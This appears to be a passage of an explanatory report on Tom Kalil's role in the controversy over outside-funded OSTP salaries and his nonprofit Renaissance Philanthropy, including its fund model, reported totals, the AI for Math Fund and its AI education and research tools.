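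Kalil had supported this way of staffing government for years. Under Obama, his team had offered to find agencies staff at no cost to them, and in 2019 he called the lending programme "very underappreciated". *Working the Refs*, a December 2022 report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, says that he spoke at the launch of the Day One Project and hosted an interview series, "Kalil's Corner", on its website. None of this shows that he arranged the salaries at OSTP.

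The watchdog counted at least 24 fellows whom the Federation of American Scientists had placed in government, and argued that many of their jobs overlapped with Schmidt's financial interests. Much of its case consists of such overlaps, and it sometimes exaggerates them. For example, it describes Convergent Research as a way for Schmidt Futures to invest in bioengineering start-ups, although Convergent's organisations are nonprofits.

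The Politico article led to several demands for information:

- On 1 April 2022, Winters argued that people who stood to profit from AI were shaping federal policy on it, and called for public money to oversee the technology. His article is about Schmidt and doesn't name Kalil.
- On 7 April, the ethics group Protect the Public's Trust asked OSTP for its communications with Schmidt Futures and about 20 other organisations. OSTP replied that this part of the request was too broad, according to Protect the Public's Trust's *FOIA Request* (2022), which the group filed in court that December.
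- On 26 April, House Republicans wrote to the White House counsel and the Office of Government Ethics. The summary in House Science Committee Republicans' *Press Releases* says OSTP had demoted a whistleblower who raised concerns about the salaries. It also calls Schmidt Futures a nonprofit foundation, which it wasn't.
- On 10 January 2023, Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked OSTP for the names and duties of everyone working there under the lending programme. He also wanted all its communications with Schmidt Futures, a request broad enough to cover Kalil's consultancy, though the letter doesn't name him.

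Wallace filed a whistleblower complaint about the potential conflicts of interest. In February 2022, before the Politico article appeared, Lander resigned after an investigation found credible evidence that he had bullied staff.

Kalil stayed at Schmidt Futures for two more years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes his departure in May 2024 as part of a wider reshuffle. The chief executive, Eric Braverman, had left the year before to start his own charitable venture with the Schmidts' support. The Schmidts also backed Kalil's next organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy.

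## What is Renaissance Philanthropy, and what has Kalil done and said about AI?

Renaissance Philanthropy is a nonprofit that designs and runs science and technology programmes for wealthy donors and foundations. Kalil launched it on 6 May 2024, with Kumar Garg, his former deputy at OSTP, as president. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, who had employed both men at Schmidt Futures, made the founding donation. Kalil would not tell The Chronicle of Philanthropy how much they gave.

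Renaissance Philanthropy's launch announcement, *Former Clinton and Obama Science Staffer Launches New Philanthropic Organization* (2024), cites a 2018 study by the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits and donors. Bridgespan found that the nearly 2,000 American individuals and families worth more than $500 million gave an average of 1.2 percent of their assets, which would be $6 million for a family with $500 million. Renaissance Philanthropy has since given the same percentage as a figure for 2023, probably by mistake.

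Garg discussed the reasons in *How a New Philanthropy Advisory Firm Aims to Drive Science and Tech*, a June 2024 article. Many of these people are busy with careers and families, and those who would like to support science often can't tell a good technical project from a bad one. Garg said that neither donors nor their advisers could keep in touch with all the researchers who have promising ideas, so an organisation should do it for them. The article called the focus on science distinctive but noted that philanthropy was already getting crowded with advisers and intermediaries, many of them also dependent on donors.

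Lack of expertise may explain only part of the low giving. Renaissance Philanthropy cites research by Barclays Private Bank in which at least 20 percent of wealthy people said they didn't know enough about charities, so many of the others may have different reasons.

### How a fund works

Renaissance Philanthropy organises its work into funds, each with one stated goal and a closing date. Its *Thesis-Driven Philanthropic Funds* explains how the staff set up a fund, which takes six to twelve months.

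Renaissance Philanthropy first looks for an expert with a goal and a donor who might pay for it. The expert becomes a fellow, typically with six months of full-time or part-time funding and some money for workshops and research. During this time, the fellow develops the "thesis", a plan for what the fund will achieve, by when and at what cost. The plan must also explain why the goal has only now come within reach, what would happen without the fund, and how to measure progress.

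The fellow then needs an anchor donor, who puts up at least 20 to 30 percent of the target. With that commitment, the fellow becomes the fund's leader. Renaissance Philanthropy provides the accounts, personnel administration and grant-making systems, and helps raise the rest. The leader makes all grant decisions. Donors can offer advice and contacts but don't vote. The fund closes after a set period, such as one, three or five years.

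One example is the Talent Mobility Fund, led by Amy Nice, an immigration lawyer who left the Biden White House in 2022. She had noticed that scientists and engineers made little use of some visas open to them, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit. Her fund works with employers, law firms, nonprofits and government agencies to increase the use of these visas, which requires no new legislation. Eric Schmidt and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy were early supporters.

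A conventional foundation has a staff and usually no closing date, and its officers or trustees approve the grants. Renaissance Philanthropy's donors choose a leader and a thesis and leave the rest to the leader, so they don't have to hire a team. Government agencies also fund research without expecting a profit, but Renaissance Philanthropy argues that bureaucracy and fear of failure can hold them back. Venture capitalists accept a lot of risk but need a financial return. Kalil told the Chronicle that they won't pay for a dataset that anyone can use for free, or for inventions meant mainly for poor communities.

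Even so, he describes his aim as "the equivalent of venture capital for public good", and the organisation compares its donors to the limited partners who put money into an investment fund. The comparison is weakest for judging results, because donors can't judge a fund manager's choices by financial returns, as investors eventually can. They have to rely on the measures in the leader's own thesis, some of which depend on expert opinion.

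Leaders can also keep their other jobs. This attracts people who would never work full-time for a foundation, but they may have to choose between colleagues and rivals when deciding whom to fund. Renaissance Philanthropy responds by looking for leaders with "deep integrity" who are open about their failures, an approach that depends heavily on picking the right person.

The job resembles that of a DARPA programme manager, who also brings an idea from outside and has a few years to pursue it.

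Renaissance Philanthropy advises against a fund when one existing team could solve the problem alone, because donors can pay that team instead. It also warns against goals that are too broad. Nice's fund, for example, concentrates on a few visas rather than the whole immigration system.

### How much money?

In May 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced that it had mobilised more than $533 million in two years and launched 22 programmes across five countries. It had raised $268 million of the money for its own programmes and funds and "unlocked" $265 million for other organisations. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists $214 million and more than ten initiatives for the first year, so the second year added about $319 million.

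The announcement reports money mobilised but gives no total for grants paid. A fund that has raised $10 million still has to choose projects and pay for them, and the researchers then have to produce something useful. The $265 million is harder to interpret because it went to other organisations. Renaissance Philanthropy can fairly take credit for gifts that donors made because of its advice or introductions, but it doesn't explain how it identified those gifts.

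Donors' announcements confirm part of the total. The Gates Foundation's public grant record, *Renaissance Philanthropy Fund* (2025), lists $550,000 committed in September 2025 for work on AI tools for teaching maths. The foundation committed another $3 million that month for coaching teachers in Africa. The trading firm XTX Markets has backed a $31.5 million mathematics fund. Together these come to about $35 million, roughly an eighth of what Renaissance Philanthropy says it raised for its own programmes.

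*Renaissance Philanthropy Fund*, a profile by Holdings, a company that sells accounting services to nonprofits, gives much smaller figures of $4.8 million in revenue and $2.4 million in assets, without stating the year. The organisation only received its tax exemption in December 2024, so the figures may cover just its first months, which would make them consistent with the larger totals. A Form 990, the annual return that American charities file with the tax authority, would show income and grants paid, but the profile doesn't include one.

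The programmes cover much more than AI. One fund supports early projects to produce hydrogen that occurs naturally underground, and another programme studies ways to slow the loss of Arctic ice. The organisation has continued to expand since the May announcement. In September 2026 the economist Jennifer Doleac told her newsletter's readers that she was building a fund there to reduce crime and violence (Doleac 2026, *What's next*).

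### The AI for Math Fund

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Formalization means rewriting the mathematics in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The work is slow and depends on definitions and theorems that others have already formalized. Lean's users collect these in a shared library called Mathlib.

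The AI for Math Fund pays for datasets, software and research that help AI systems and mathematicians work together, much of it involving Lean. Kalil justified the fund in Markets Media's *XTX Markets Is Founding Donor of AI for Math Fund* by saying that combining AI and mathematics could advance mathematics, improve the reasoning of AI systems, and help with "the synthesis of verifiable code".

The second reason is that a computer can check the proofs. When an AI model writes a proof in ordinary English, a false step can sound convincing, and someone has to find the mistake. If the model writes in Lean, the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so developers can test huge numbers of attempts automatically. The third reason is that the same method applies to software. A programmer writes down exactly what a program must do, and the AI system produces both the program and a proof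 that it meets those requirements. Kalil has also said this could make software and hardware more secure.

He described a more modest tool in Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024). He said the ultimate goal was a digital assistant for mathematicians like the ones programmers already had. It could eventually help researchers, or the AI itself, make new discoveries.

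XTX Markets, founded by the billionaire Alex Gerko, contributed $9.2 million when the fund launched in December 2024. The fund received 280 applications, and enough were good that XTX raised its contribution to $18 million, according to the University of Cambridge, where one of the winning teams works. In September 2025 the fund announced its first 29 grants, of up to $1 million each. If the whole $18 million went to these projects, the average grant was about $620,000.

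In March 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX announced another $13.5 million, with $10.5 million for a second round of grants and $3 million for very small grants and other ways of building up the field (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026). Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* lists August 2026 as the date for second-round decisions. Winners must make all their code, data and results freely available.

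XTX appears to have supplied all of the $31.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy wants leaders to use an anchor donor's gift to attract other donors, but this fund doesn't seem to have attracted any yet.

One of the first grants went to Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. According to Jasutan's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, he is recruiting four postgraduate researchers to translate the statements of hundreds of recent theorems into Lean over two years. They don't have to translate the proofs, because Lean accepts a statement with the word "sorry" in place of its proof. Other people can then build on the statement or try to prove it. AI developers can use such a collection to train their systems and test them on current research.

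David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won a grant to connect Mathlib to a large database of objects from number theory, MIT News reported. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* lists other winning projects, including a tool called LeanTutor and assistants for Isabelle, another proof-checking system.

By the summer of 2026 some of the money had supported new software. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. Viktor Kunčak, one of the 2025 winners, supervised the work. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) is an attempt to make automated proving in Lean more efficient. Both papers acknowledge the fund's support, which shows that its money reached active research groups fairly quickly, but not whether they would have done the work anyway. That is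 harder to establish, and it matters more because the fund says it chooses projects that are less likely to happen without it.

AI has since advanced far beyond the abilities assumed in the first grants. When Imperial announced Buzzard's project, Jasutan described existing AI proof tools as limited to school-level mathematics. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude completed the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, producing about 14 million lines of checked Lean code, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Buzzard had been working on the same proof since 2024, funded by EPSRC, a British public research funder, rather than the AI for Math Fund.

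This weakens the case for paying people to translate mathematics by hand. There may be more need for people to review machine-written mathematics and fit it into a library that others can use. Renaissance Philanthropy already houses the Mathlib Initiative, which hires professional reviewers because volunteers could not keep up. In 2025 Gerko gave $10 million to the initiative and to a new interface from the Lean FRO, a focused research organization founded in 2023. The Lean FRO is part of Convergent Research, the nonprofit that Kalil chairs.

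Kalil said in March 2026 that many of the first winners were "setting the standard" for AI in mathematical research. He also said that the partnership with XTX was inspiring more investment in formalization in computer science, physics and quantum science, but he gave no examples.

### AI for schools and donors

Several of the organisation's education programmes also depend on AI. The Learning Engineering Virtual Institute develops AI tools meant to double the rate at which low-income middle-school students learn maths. In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy launched LEVI Literacy, which aims to use AI tools to halve the number of struggling readers. STEP-AI, which explores AI coaching for teachers in sub-Saharan Africa, followed in May, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Insights*. These targets are ambitious, and the announcements don't yet include test results.

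The organisation is also building an AI research tool, Overhang, to help people decide what to fund. It first searches for possible ways to tackle a problem and lists thousands of them. An expert helps narrow these down, and the system then writes detailed reports on the best candidates, estimating their costs and benefits. In Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Trillion-Dollar Industry Deserves a Better Engine*, the developers say that a search on Arctic sea ice overlapped significantly with a report that climate experts had spent months on.

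The developers say the system has poor judgement, gives answers that vary a lot, and produces figures that look more precise than they are. It also tends to drift towards conventional ideas that already have funding, which is a serious problem for a tool meant to find neglected ones. The developers say they haven't solved this. For now, they want people to use the system to find options but make the final decisions themselves.

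### What Kalil has said about AI

Most of Kalil's comments on AI concern its use in research. In 2024 he told the Chronicle that donors should consider "self-driving" laboratories, where robots run experiments and AI analyses the data to help decide what to try next. He said such a laboratory typically costs a few million dollars. He wanted them because developing a new material takes 17 to 20 years, which he considers too slow for dealing with climate change.

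The Chronicle also reported that he was still involved with Future House, a Schmidt Futures project that aims to create an "A.I. Scientist". It didn't describe his role.

In his 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kalil gave AI safety as an example of existential risk research that people might want an agency such as DARPA to fund. They would need to find a scientist to propose and run the research, as with any new subject at such an agency.

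That scientist would have to answer the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions named after a former DARPA director. The questions cover what the project is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new about the approach, who will care if it works, the risks, the cost, the time needed and how to check for success. A scientist with only a general worry that advanced AI might be dangerous would struggle to answer them, but one proposing a specific way to detect or prevent a failure might be able to.

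Kalil used engineered pathogens as his example, so applying the details to AI safety goes beyond what he said, though it is a natural extension of his advice. He was explaining how to get research started at an agency, and he didn't say in that passage how dangerous he thought AI was. In his comments on the AI for Math Fund and self-driving laboratories, he doesn't discuss that danger or how governments should regulate AI, so those comments don't show his position on either question.

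Outside AI, Renaissance Philanthropy published an explanation in November 2025 of why it would not fund research towards creating mirror organisms, according to the headlines in its *Insights*. Mirror organisms are hypothetical living things made from mirror images of the molecules found in nature, and some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them.
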